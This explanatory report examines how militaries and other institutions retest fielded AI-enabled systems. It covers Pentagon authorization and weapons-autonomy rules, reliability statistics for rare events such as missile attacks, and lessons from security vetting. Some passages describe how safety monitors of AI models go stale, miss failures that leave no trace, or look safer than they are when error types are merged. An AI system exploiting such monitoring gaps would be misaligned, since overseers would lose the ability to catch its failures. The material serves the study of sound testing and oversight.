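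Software updates can introduce new faults, as they did in the F-35 fighter. Its program office planned to release new software every six months. In its annual report for fiscal year 2020, the director's office found that changes meant to add capabilities or fix faults often made the software less stable and damaged other functions. Like the 200 new errors in the earlier example, these regressions were hidden, and some were discovered only when pilots flew the new version.

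Later, fielding came before testing. The government stopped accepting new F-35s in July 2023 because the software for an upgraded onboard computer wasn't ready, and resumed deliveries a year later with a partial version of the software suitable for training. The director's report for fiscal year 2024 put the dedicated operational test of the upgrade in mid-to-late fiscal year 2026, about two years after units began to receive the jets.

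### Continuous authorization to operate

Before the military can use a computer system, a senior leader called the authorizing official must accept its cybersecurity risk. Traditionally, a team assessed the system against a long list of security controls, such as who may log in and how quickly staff install patches. The official then signed an authorization to operate, which usually had to be renewed after three years. A large change before then could require a new assessment, so teams had a reason to save up their updates.

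Continuous authorization to operate removes the fixed renewal date. In February 2022, the department's senior information security officer set three conditions for it.

| Condition | What the authorizing official must see | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | The current state of the security controls, as close to real time as possible | An administrator can log in with only a password |
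| Active cyber defense | Staff who can detect and counter attacks as they happen | A hired attacker goes unnoticed for a week |
| Secure development | An approved process that scans code and tracks where its components came from | A release contains a component with a known flaw |

Software can check many controls automatically, including passwords, patches, settings and activity logs. People still have to check others, such as locked server rooms and staff training. As long as the overall risk stays within agreed limits, the team can release new versions without asking for another authorization. If the risk exceeds those limits, the official can withdraw the authorization.

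In effect, the official approves a team and its way of working along with the product. That is reasonable for security, because a process that scans every release for known flaws will catch most of them. It is a weaker basis for approving a learned model, because the same training process can produce different models. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems, gives this reason, which is also familiar from avionics.

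In September 2025, the department announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct that extends continuous monitoring from individual systems to the whole department. The construct has five phases, from design to operations, and relies on automation and on agencies accepting one another's assessments. Officials said the older framework depended too much on static checklists and manual work.

### A secure system can still give wrong answers

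Neither the construct nor a continuous authorization measures a model's accuracy. Suppose a model that identifies ships in satellite pictures is right 92 percent of the time in summer but only 70 percent in winter, when sea ice appears in the pictures. Every patch is current, every login is legitimate and nobody has altered the model's files, so the authorizing official sees no problem.

Security monitoring does help with one part of recertification, confirming that the model in use is the one the authority approved. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file, will almost certainly change if anyone alters even one of the model's weights. A department instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026 has a similar purpose. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, teams that use AI to write or test software must record the models, versions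 and significant datasets involved. They must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical or security-critical functions.

The department also has separate documents for testing security, including a manual released in March (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*). A commander who hears that an AI system is "continuously authorized" should therefore ask separately when someone last measured its accuracy, and under what conditions.

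### What Directive 3000.09 requires after a change

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), contains the rules for retesting armed systems. Its testing rules cover both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, while a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

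After the first operational test, any further change must undergo suitable testing to ensure that it has not weakened critical safety features. The testing must also identify new operating states, which describe what the system is doing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation may require additional tests for each new or revised state. Changes to the state transition matrix, which describes how the system can move between states, may require a new operational test of the whole system.

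Suppose a ship's gun can be searching, tracking, waiting for permission or firing. An update that lets it go straight from tracking to firing changes the matrix, so it could lead to a full operational test. If engineers retrain the gun's classifier and it starts to track fishing boats, the four states and the transitions between them stay the same. The developer would still have to check the safety features, but on a narrow reading of the clause, the retraining would not require a new operational test even though it endangers fishermen.

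A separate duty partly fills this gap by requiring the military service that owns a weapon to monitor for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing. For weapons that need senior approval, reviewers must also confirm before fielding that someone will watch for changes in the data and in how troops use the system. A new enemy decoy can therefore be a reason to retest an unmodified weapon, whereas change rules outside defense mostly concern modifications.

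Some changes also need new approval from senior leaders. Three senior officials, including the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ enough to put it outside the original approval. As under the EU's AI Act, a broad first approval leads to fewer reviews later. In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, but the waiver does not cover the directive's testing rules.

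The Department of Defense's directive exempts several kinds of weapon from senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that destroy missiles, drones or other equipment to defend ships or bases from sudden attack. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, cyber tools or systems that aren't weapons. Software that only suggests targets to a headquarters may therefore fall outside it, even if officers come to accept nearly every suggestion.

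That limit could become more important. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, covers a revision of military targeting doctrine that officials approved in April 2026. The revised doctrine describes a move from systems in which a person initiates an action to systems in which AI initiates it and a person monitors. Such a move can make a tolerable error rate dangerous even if the model stays the same. The department told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a person is always involved in critical decisions.

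On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and ordered a review of it every year. The 2023 edition sets no review interval for the weapons themselves, so a weapon whose owner notices no change could stay in service for a decade without another operational test.

### The testing manual and the guidance around it

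The 2024 manual applies to AI-enabled systems in general, armed or not, and is more specific about what happens after a system is fielded. Program managers must decide in advance which criteria will trigger new operational tests. The test strategy must include a monitoring plan and list the performance measures that must be rechecked as sensors, data and threats change. Test organizations must enable timely detection of data drift and support ways to switch the system off, return to an earlier version or use a safer mode.

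The Department of Defense also requires a set of test cases that developers never see. The set must share no cases with the training data, reflect realistic operations and include unfamiliar conditions. The manual provides for the set to grow over time. As with the runway finder, keeping the cases secret matters most when a developer submits many versions.

These duties are mandatory, but the manual doesn't specify a trigger threshold or how often to check. A program could set its trigger at a 2-point or a 20-point drop in accuracy and check monthly or yearly, so the strictness of the scheme depends on whoever reviews the plan.

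The manual also excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI, including language models, until methods for testing them mature. General test policy still applies to these systems, but the department's most detailed rules on AI testing don't.

According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information center, instructions and manuals set out what programs must do, while guidebooks explain how to do it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is in the second group.

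| Document | Status | Main content for fielded systems | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Mandatory for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Test changes; monitor design and surroundings | No fixed interval for retesting |
| Manual 5000.101 | Mandatory for most AI-enabled systems | Set triggers; monitor; keep secret test cases | Excludes generative AI |
| Chief Digital and AI Office guidance | Mostly advisory | Test methods, measures and software tools | Programs can often choose other methods |
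| 2025 guidebook | Advisory | Methods for developmental testing | Creates no duties of its own |

The Chief Digital and AI Office coordinates the department's use of AI. Directive 3000.09 makes it responsible for issuing guidance on how to test AI in weapons, and the office also publishes test frameworks and software that programs can use. Some of its advice is more than a suggestion, because the manual requires programs to show that they follow the department's ethical principles for AI, for instance that a system is reliable and that operators can turn it off, and refers them to the office's toolkit for details.

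### Fewer testers and a 30-day target

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant work that the law did not require, and that the office was slowing the delivery of good systems to troops. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

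The cut directly affects the retesting clause in Directive 3000.09, because the director must call for any extra tests of a new operating state, and someone has to study the change first. With half the staff and more frequent releases, the office will have less time to study each one. The services' own test agencies still do most of the testing, so the number of tests need not fall by half. Independent review of their plans will probably suffer more, and it matters most where the manual lets the program set the numbers.

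Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 then required the Chief Digital and AI Office to make it possible to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Buyers must treat this as a main criterion when choosing a supplier. The strategy also created a board that can waive requirements not set by law, and it lists testing and certification among the possible obstacles. The manual is department policy, so the board could presumably waive parts of it, but it could not waive the law on operational tests of major weapons.

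The 30-day target applies mainly to generative AI, which the testing manual leaves out, because the newest commercial models are mostly generative. The models that change most often therefore have the least detailed rules for retesting.

Work ordered in a June White House memorandum could narrow the gap. The memorandum gave defense and intelligence officials 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for testing AI, including methods for systems already in use. White House officials are to review the methods before any publication, and some may be classified. The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would give testers a fixed version to certify, which many customers of hosted models lack.

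### The case for speed

Supporters of faster fielding argue that delay also causes deaths. The June memorandum blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that kept the best technology from troops while rivals kept building their own. It calls for closing the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. The targeting doctrine says that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress in AI may require fully autonomous systems. The January strategy accepts imperfect models on the grounds that moving too slowly is the greater risk.

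The argument is strongest when an enemy adapts. Suppose a model detects 90 percent of hostile drones until the enemy changes their shape, and then detects only 60 percent. A retrained version detects 85 percent. If 1,000 drones attack during a six-month test of the retrained version, the old model, still in service, misses 250 more than the new one would have. Directive 3000.09 also addresses this problem by requiring testers to confirm that developers can reprogram a weapon's algorithms quickly.

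Some supporters of faster adoption also want different evidence. Hegseth set up Project Agincourt in September 2026 to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which systems the department expands and which it cuts. They say no system will be declared ready on paper. The F-35 gives their view some support, because even under the traditional sequence the department delivered jets before the operational test of their upgrade.

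Outside experts have also called for more efficient testing. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, recommends adapting test safety rules written for crewed systems (CNAS, 2025). A test crash of an uncrewed aircraft can be expensive, but it doesn't kill a pilot.

### What testers and auditors ask for

Test officials reply that AI makes realistic testing more necessary. The manual, approved by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 2024, explains that AI models often depend on operating conditions in ways that are hard to anticipate. A model can do well on stored images and fail when a real sensor vibrates or an operator misunderstands its output. CNAS likewise warns that technical performance measures may not match performance in operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Admiral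 Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, urged troops to be "very careful" about bringing AI into the use of lethal force.

Auditors don't oppose fast releases. In a 2023 study, GAO found that successful companies developed complex products in rapid cycles and used customer feedback to improve each version. Those companies also checked each design along the way, whereas the F-35 program released software quickly without first finding enough of the faults.

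Combat performance is also less informative than it sounds. A unit usually knows whether its drone hit something, but may not know what it hit or which targets it ignored. Troops may also stop using a model in conditions where it fails, which improves its record without improving the model. West and Strasiser sensibly want commanders in the Pacific and Europe to choose different mixes of systems, but a good record in one region is then weak evidence of how a system will perform in the other.

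A Senate committee's defense bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget and operational test authority, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Putting testers closer to users could reveal practical problems sooner. But the command would be judging systems whose success justifies its budget, and the independent office that might check its work has lost half its staff.

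A 30-day target allows time for some useful tests. In the earlier comparison of two versions, specialists who need two minutes for each case could review all 500 disagreements in about 17 hours. Comparing language models takes longer because two differently worded answers may both be right. An exercise that shows how troops react to the new model's mistakes can take months to arrange. The department could release the model to a small group for low-risk work after the first comparison, and wait for the exercise before letting anyone use it to choose targets.

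## Warning classifiers whose critical events never occur

Exercises can show how troops use a model that chooses targets, but some military systems are built for an event that may never happen. One example is a classifier that examines satellite and radar data to help officers decide whether a missile attack has begun. A **demand** is an occasion on which a protective or warning system has to act, and the only real demand on this classifier is an attack.

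Suppose the classifier makes a decision every ten seconds, or about 3.2 million a year. A year without a false alarm is good evidence that it raises fewer than one per million decisions. But with no attacks that year, the share of attacks it would miss could still be anything from 0 to 100 percent. A classifier stuck on "no attack" because of a fault would have the same record.

Testers have to supply the attacks themselves because the correct label for every case in a random sample is "no attack". Labeling a random sample would reveal resistant bacteria to a hospital, but here it can't show whether the classifier would detect an attack.

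### The rule of three

A short calculation gives the number of test attacks they need. If the classifier misses each attack with probability p, and the tests are independent, it detects all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. Testers can reject any value of p that would make such a perfect result less than 5 percent likely. The highest value they can't reject satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

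p ≈ 3 / n

This is the **rule of three**. If n demands produce no failures, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure probability is below about 3/n. The table uses the exact formula when n is small.

| Test attacks, all detected | Highest plausible miss probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A claim that the classifier misses at most 1 attack in 1,000 therefore requires about 3,000 test attacks with no misses. If the classifier misses one, the claim requires about 4,700.

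The tests must also be representative, so each kind of attack should be as common in the tests as it would be in reality. Nobody knows those frequencies for a nuclear war. Independence is a problem too, since 3,000 slight variations on one scenario provide much less evidence than 3,000 different scenarios. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how assessors can include their doubts about independence in the calculation.

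### The 1993 arguments about the limits of testing

Two papers in 1993 argued that testing could not show that software met the strictest safety requirements. One figure often quoted for airliners was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered software that had run for t₀ hours without failing. If failures occur at a constant rate, and the assessor starts with no opinion about that rate, the chance of another t hours without a failure is

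t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failing, the software has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only a 1 percent chance of lasting another 100,000. To have an even chance of lasting a billion more hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours without failing, or about 114,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining other kinds of evidence would support slightly stronger claims, but nowhere near strong enough ones. Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. In one command and control system, nearly 12 times as much testing made the average time to the next failure less than four times as long. A developer's good record also helps only a little. If all ten of a company's earlier projects met the requirement, an assessor with no other information should put the chance that the next one does at 11 in 12.

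In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Engineers who tested 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

They allowed a partial exception for systems that receive few inputs and can process each test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time for the same requirement is about 1.1 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second and 16 days for one that receives a single input a month.

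A missile-warning classifier can raise a false alarm on any of its millions of decisions, but it can miss an attack only when there is one. A computer could run 3,000 test attacks in five minutes, at a tenth of a second each, but it is difficult to obtain 3,000 realistic attacks.

Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point when they returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so more of the doubt now concerned the test equipment and the method of judging the answers. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what engineers can demonstrate, since the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence it is practical to collect. The problem persists in driverless cars, where *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing learned components, still describes it as impractical to demonstrate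 very low rates of catastrophic failure by mileage alone.

### What an old record proves after a change

Later work examines how much of a good record still counts as evidence after an update or a change of surroundings. It uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the beliefs they can defend and then calculate the worst conclusion consistent with them.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, start with an old system that fails on a known share p of its demands. If an assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse is c, the highest expected failure probability for the new one is

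1 − c × (1 − p)

Suppose the old classifier misses 1 attack in 1,000. With 99 percent confidence that the update did not make it worse, the new version's worst-case miss rate is 1.1 percent, and with 90 percent confidence it is 10.1 percent. Nearly all of this comes from doubt about the update, because a worse version might miss every attack. Direct tests quickly make that implausible. Under the same assumptions, 100 successful tests of the new version would reduce the 10.1 percent to about 0.14 percent.

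Treating the old system's record as if it belonged to the new one is too optimistic, even if the assessor is certain the new system is better. Littlewood and colleagues apply the same warning to old software in new surroundings. Engineers reused a guidance unit from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5, believing the new conditions would be no harder on it. They were wrong, and the first Ariane 5 broke up less than a minute after launch in 1996.

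Little of the evidence carries over even when the surroundings change for the better. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a driverless car that has operated in a city in winter and now has to operate there in summer. The assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous, and starts out 80 percent confident that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 traffic scenarios in either season. The aim is to show that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 in summer. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the assessor can be at least 84.4 percent confident of this. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises the figure to 89.9 percent, which only about 120 more summer scenarios would also do. More winter driving adds less and less, because it can't remove the doubt about whether summer is more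 dangerous.

Those calculations count every failure alike, but a warning system can make two kinds of error, which need separate records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when it should. In their analysis, an assessor who knows only that a single error occurred can regain confidence after enough further successes, but one who knows which kind it was may never regain it, because under some starting beliefs a good monitor would almost never make that kind of error. Records that combine the two kinds can therefore make a monitor look safer than it is.

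Combining false alarms and missed attacks into one error rate would be even worse for missile warning. If no attack occurs, a classifier that would miss every attack but raises only three false alarms in 3.2 million decisions has a combined error rate of about one in a million.

### Hidden failures and proof tests

A system that passed all its tests can later break without anyone noticing, which engineers call a **hidden failure**. For example, a smoke alarm with a dead sensor is as quiet as a working one when there is no smoke. Engineers look for hidden failures with a **proof test**, in which they deliberately create the condition the system should respond to, such as by blowing smoke at the alarm.

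Suppose hidden failures occur λ times a year, and engineers test the system every T years and immediately repair anything they find. The chance of a failure between two tests is about λT. A failure at a random moment lasts for half the interval on average, like a problem that began between periodic reinvestigations. The share of time for which the system is out of action is therefore

Average unavailability ≈ λT / 2

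With λ at 0.02 a year, or one failure every 50 years, the results are as follows.

| Interval between proof tests | Average unavailability |
|---|---|
| Five weeks | 0.1% |
| One year | 1% |
| Five years | 5% |

With a proof test every five years, an attack at a random time has a 5 percent chance of coming while the system is broken. A working system also misses some attacks. If the classifier misses 1 attack in 1,000 when it is working and has a proof test every year, its total miss probability is about 1.1 percent. The 3,000 tests before certification measured only the miss rate of the working classifier, which is about a tenth of that total.

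The formula assumes that a proof test finds every fault. Suppose a yearly test finds only 80 percent of them, and the rest remain until a full overhaul every ten years. Average unavailability is then 2.8 percent. Running the same test every month would lower it only to about 2.1 percent, because the test would still miss the other 20 percent of faults.

For a learned model, hidden failures include a faulty update, a sensor that has grown less sensitive, and a new enemy missile whose exhaust the model doesn't recognize. Engineers can estimate a sensor's failure rate from many similar units, but they have no such statistics for new missiles. A proof test that replays recordings of old missiles would not reveal that the model fails to recognize a new one.

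### The false warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983

During the Cold War, operation did expose serious faults in missile-warning systems. The three best-known cases were all false alarms.

On November 9, 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. Fighters took off, but officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and ended the alert within minutes.

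In 1980, NORAD continuously sent messages to confirm that its communications link worked. They had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles detected, so a fault in the link could look like an attack. That June, a faulty chip in the communications equipment replaced zeros with 2s, and bomber crews started their engines.

On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system signaled five missile launches from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction because he judged that a real attack would involve far more missiles. The system had apparently misclassified sunlight on high clouds as rocket exhaust.

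These cases provided information that laboratory tests had not. In the two American cases, the fault was outside the software that detects missiles. All three cases also tested the officers, who had reasons to doubt the computers and, in the American cases, could check other sensors.

But learning only from false alarms can make a system worse at detecting attacks. Suppose engineers respond to a false alarm by telling the classifier to ignore brief flashes near sunlit clouds. False alarms fall from four a year to one, but the share of attacks the classifier would miss rises from 1 to 5 percent. Because no attacks occur, the operating record shows only the drop in false alarms. Each such correction should therefore require a new set of test attacks, including launches under sunlit clouds.

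### Substitutes for a real attack

There are four main ways to supply the missing demands. A red team is a group that plays the enemy.

| Substitute | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Thousands of varied attacks | May omit whatever would fool the classifier |
| Injected test signals | Test the real computers, links and crews | Usually bypass the sensors |
| Recorded launches | Real missiles seen by real sensors | Few, and seldom part of a large attack |
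| Red teams | Deliberate attempts at deception | Depend on the team's skill, budget and rules |

Only simulation is likely to produce 3,000 large attacks. Its results are least convincing when the same simulator produced the training data, because the classifier may have learned the simulator's quirks, much as the Covid-19 models learned to tell adults from children. A second simulator, built by people who had no part in the first, would be a better test.

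Injecting test signals during normal work can measure how often a classifier misses them. Some airport X-ray machines insert images of weapons into pictures of ordinary bags and record whether the screener notices. A warning center that injected 20 signals a day would reach 3,000 in five months. But the 1979 alert shows the danger of mixing test data with live data. The center would need a separate channel, or a mark that the classifier can't detect but that lets software remove test warnings before they leave the building.

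Recorded launches are the best check on the sensors. Early-warning satellites detect missile tests and space launches, and American satellites detected Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. A classifier that reliably detects single launches could still fail when hundreds of missiles rise at once and the enemy is jamming the radars. Testers also can't evaluate the classifier on launches that developers trained it on.

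### Attacks that the designers didn't imagine

The common objection to all these substitutes is that they test only attacks somebody thought of. It is least true of recorded launches, since foreign engineers designed those missiles, and a red team at least adds other people's ideas. But the objection correctly identifies a limit that more tests of the same kind can't overcome. If a share u of possible attacks are of kinds that the tests don't cover, then

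Miss probability = (1 − u) × (miss probability for covered kinds) + u × (miss probability for new kinds)

If u is 10 percent and the miss probability for the covered kinds is 0.1 percent, the total miss probability could be as high as 10.1 percent. Ten million more simulations of the covered kinds would lower that by at most 0.1 percentage points.

The agency can learn something about the second term by testing the classifier on new types of missile. When another country launches one, testers run the classifier on the recording before developers add it to the training data. Suppose it detects 18 of 20 new types at the first attempt. The best estimate of the total is then about 1.1 percent, and the 95 percent upper limit is about 3 percent, because 20 is a small sample. These figures assume that an enemy's wartime attacks would differ no more from the training data than its peacetime tests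 do, but an enemy who knows how the classifier works would choose an attack that differs more.

A second kind of sensor helps, but less than multiplying the two miss rates suggests. If a satellite and a radar each miss 1 percent of attacks, and their misses are unrelated, both miss only 1 attack in 10,000. If half of each one's misses are attacks the other also misses, both miss 1 in 200. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written programs failed together more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are difficult for any program.

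They also suggest designing the wider system so that it doesn't need such extreme reliability from the software. British nuclear guidance of the time did not allow anyone to assume a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, however good the evidence. For missile warning, the equivalent is to certify the classifier only as an extra source of alarms, and not to treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that there is no attack. Officers would keep watching the sensor data as they did before. This saves no staff, and after years without an alarm the officers may come to rely on the classifier anyway, so their attention needs testing too.

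### Spies as rare demands

A vetting system faces a demand when a cleared person begins to spy. If an agency finds no spies for ten years, either there were none or its checks missed them, and its records look the same in both cases. The records do show how many innocent people set off alerts, so, as with missile warning, false alarms are the error the agency can measure during such a period.

In one respect, spies are a harder problem than missiles, because a missed missile attack soon becomes obvious. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests during the nine years he sold secrets to Moscow before his arrest in 1994. Robert Hanssen of the FBI spied on and off for more than 20 years. Until investigators identified them, both men would have counted as vetting successes.

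Agencies could test today's alert rules on real cases by running them on the past records of known spies, much as a warning center replays recorded launches. If the rules flagged all of 30 known spies, the rule of three would put the miss probability below about 10 percent, but only for spies like those 30. The sample includes only spies who were caught, so it leaves out any who left no trace. The rules may also have been written with these cases in mind, which would make the cases training data.

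An agency can also inject test signals. It could add an invented employee with an arrest record to its databases and time how long an alert takes to reach a reviewer. This inexpensive proof test of the software and staff would reveal a broken data feed that nobody had noticed, but it doesn't test whether a careful spy would trigger any alert. Undercover officers who pose as foreign agents and offer employees money come closer to a real demand, but they can damage trust among loyal staff, and they test only the kinds of approach they think of.

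A full reinvestigation is a broader proof test because interviews can uncover conduct that no database records. It still finds only some spies. If it can detect half of them, doing it twice as often would catch that half sooner but still miss the rest.

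## Why periodic full revalidation is still needed

A review that misses half of all spies can still be worth its cost if nothing else would have found the ones it catches. For a model, the equivalent is **full revalidation**, which means repeating the whole body of tests behind a certification against current conditions, not only the tests that a change seems to affect. The argument for doing this on a schedule, even when no monitor has raised an alarm, has five premises:

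1. Monitors measure only what their designers chose to measure.
2. Some failures leave no trace in those measurements.
3. Monitors and their baselines also go out of date.
4. Small approved changes add up.
5. The standard for an acceptable model changes.

The conclusion also holds only if a scheduled review finds some of these problems early enough to justify its cost, and critics of periodic reinvestigation doubt that it does.

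### Testing the premises

An operator can always add another measurement, but each addition brings more false alarms, and designers tend to choose measurements with past failures in mind. For example, a rule that looks for overdue debts won't flag an employee who suddenly has unexplained wealth.

The second premise holds for any hospital that monitors only inputs and outputs, because some changes in outcomes alter neither. Labeling a random sample catches many of these changes, so full revalidation mostly adds coverage of rare cases. Suppose 1 percent of patients have had a kidney transplant, and the model's accuracy for them falls from 95 to 50 percent. A quarterly sample of 820 patients includes about eight of them. The expected number of errors in the whole sample rises from 41 to about 45, well short of the 52 that would raise an alarm. If testers instead check the model on 20 transplant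 patients, they should find about ten errors, compared with one before the drop in accuracy. The hospital could also check transplant patients separately within its random sample, but someone would have to think of doing so, and checking hundreds of such groups every quarter would bring back the false alarms.

Monitors can become unreliable in less obvious ways. The cumulative-sum chart described earlier gives a false alarm about every 930 days if the daily error rate has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the hospital then treats half as many patients, the standard deviation rises to about 2.8 points and false alarms come about every 94 days. Staff who don't know the reason may raise the alarm limit or stop checking the chart.

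The systems behind the monitors can fail too. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Personnel Vetting, Security Clearance Reform, and Trusted Workforce 2.0* (2026), the record of a July 2024 hearing, describes the sudden deletion of 90 terabytes of data in September 2023 from the computer system meant to support continuous vetting. Backups saved the data. Six months earlier, officials had told the committee that the project was making great progress, and the committee's chairman wondered whether Congress would have learned the truth without the accident. But the third premise supports a narrower check than full revalidation, such as a hospital feeding its monitor a batch of deliberately altered cases every year to see whether the alarm goes off.

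Comparing each update with the certified version partly answers the fourth premise, because it stops accuracy from declining gradually. But it doesn't catch mistakes in the change impact analyses. Suppose analysts have a 3 percent chance of overlooking an affected part in each update. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that they overlook at least one over 36 monthly updates is 67 percent. Full revalidation repeats the tests they decided to skip, so it checks their judgment as well as the model.

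The fifth premise is the weakest. Standards do change. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025) notes that officials clarified in 2021 that past marijuana use need not rule out a clearance. But the authority knows when a rule changes, so it can order a review then without waiting for a scheduled date. A schedule helps only when expectations change without an announcement, for example because a better model has become available. Many hospitals kept Epic's first sepsis model long after its successor came out.

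### The case against scheduled reviews

The United States had good reasons to drop periodic reinvestigation. The gaps between reviews were long, and the reviews increasingly ran late. GAO found that fewer agencies met their timeliness goals for reinvestigations in fiscal year 2016 than in fiscal year 2012.

Reinvestigations also competed with new applications for the same investigators. According to the Performance Accountability Council, a data breach in 2015 led to a sharp loss of investigative capacity, and a large backlog followed. Processing a Top Secret clearance took 411 days before the reforms and 141 by early 2021. Every routine review of someone with no known problem delayed other cases, including some with a reason for concern.

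Much of this applies to models. A hospital whose specialists can label 3,280 cases a year could use all the labels in one annual review or check 63 random cases a week. With the same labeling effort, the weekly checks would usually reveal a sudden fall in accuracy months sooner. If only average accuracy mattered, the hospital should replace the annual review with weekly checks.

Critics can also point out that reinvestigation sometimes failed when it did take place.

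### Aldrich Ames and the 1991 reinvestigation

In April 1985, Ames, a CIA officer with money troubles, offered secrets to the Soviet Embassy in Washington for $50,000. That June he handed over documents identifying more than ten top-level CIA and FBI sources. A U.S. Senate report describes what the CIA learned about him over the following years.

| Date | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| May 1986 | He reacted to a polygraph question about approaches by foreign intelligence services | The examiner accepted his explanation |
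| November 1989 | A colleague reported that he was living beyond his means; he had bought a $540,000 house with no mortgage on record | An investigator opened a financial inquiry |
| January 1990 | The Treasury Department found three large currency transactions | The investigator left for a two-month course and nobody took over |
| September 1990 | A routine credit check found nothing unusual | None |
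| April 1991 | In his reinvestigation, colleagues described his spending and a cash purchase of the house | A security officer saw no counterintelligence implications |
| April 1991 | A polygraph indicated deception about foreign contacts | He passed a second session four days later |

The 1991 reinvestigation of Ames found the right facts, but the CIA misjudged them. The polygraph examiners didn't have the results of the background investigation, which the agency completed on the day of the first session. The review may even have helped Ames, because passing the polygraph made investigators less suspicious. After a report from Colombia that his wife's family was well off, they paused the inquiry that fall. The FBI didn't arrest him until February 1994.

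The CIA's periodic reviews were also narrow in scope. They covered only the latest five years and did not always include a close look at an employee's finances, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Spy Suspect Eluded CIA Safeguards*.

Two of the Treasury's three records on Ames were cash deposits of $13,000 in 1985 and $15,000 in 1986. Continuous vetting, with its automated checks, might have flagged the first within weeks, more than four years before anyone at the CIA asked. But Ames generally split his cash into deposits of less than $10,000 to avoid bank reports, and when the CIA did receive the Treasury records, it made no progress with them for months. The case is better evidence of poor follow-up than of a flaw in either kind of review. A hospital can reduce the risk of poor follow-up by setting pass marks before it retests a model, so that nobody can explain away a bad result.

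Ames also said later that he might not have started spying if he had known that he would face a polygraph the next year. His previous one had been in 1976. One spy's hindsight is weak evidence, but knowing that a review is scheduled may deter some people whom the review would not catch. A frozen model can't be deterred, though its developer may take more care if a retest is coming.

### How much earlier record checks find problems

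The official case for continuous vetting rests largely on the Defense Department's averages, which show detection three years earlier for people with Top Secret clearances and seven years earlier for those with Secret clearances. The Performance Accountability Council calls the results "staggering". A senior defense official told the Senate Intelligence Committee at the 2024 hearing that the department was finding potentially concerning behavior "significantly sooner".

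Individual cases support the claim that the checks are fast. Besides the warrant for attempted murder, Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program* describes a terrorism alert that arrived in January 2021, three days after the person was enrolled.

The averages cover "potentially adverse information", which includes alerts that turn out not to matter. They also exclude problems the checks missed, so a problem that leaves no record can't lower the average however long it lasts.

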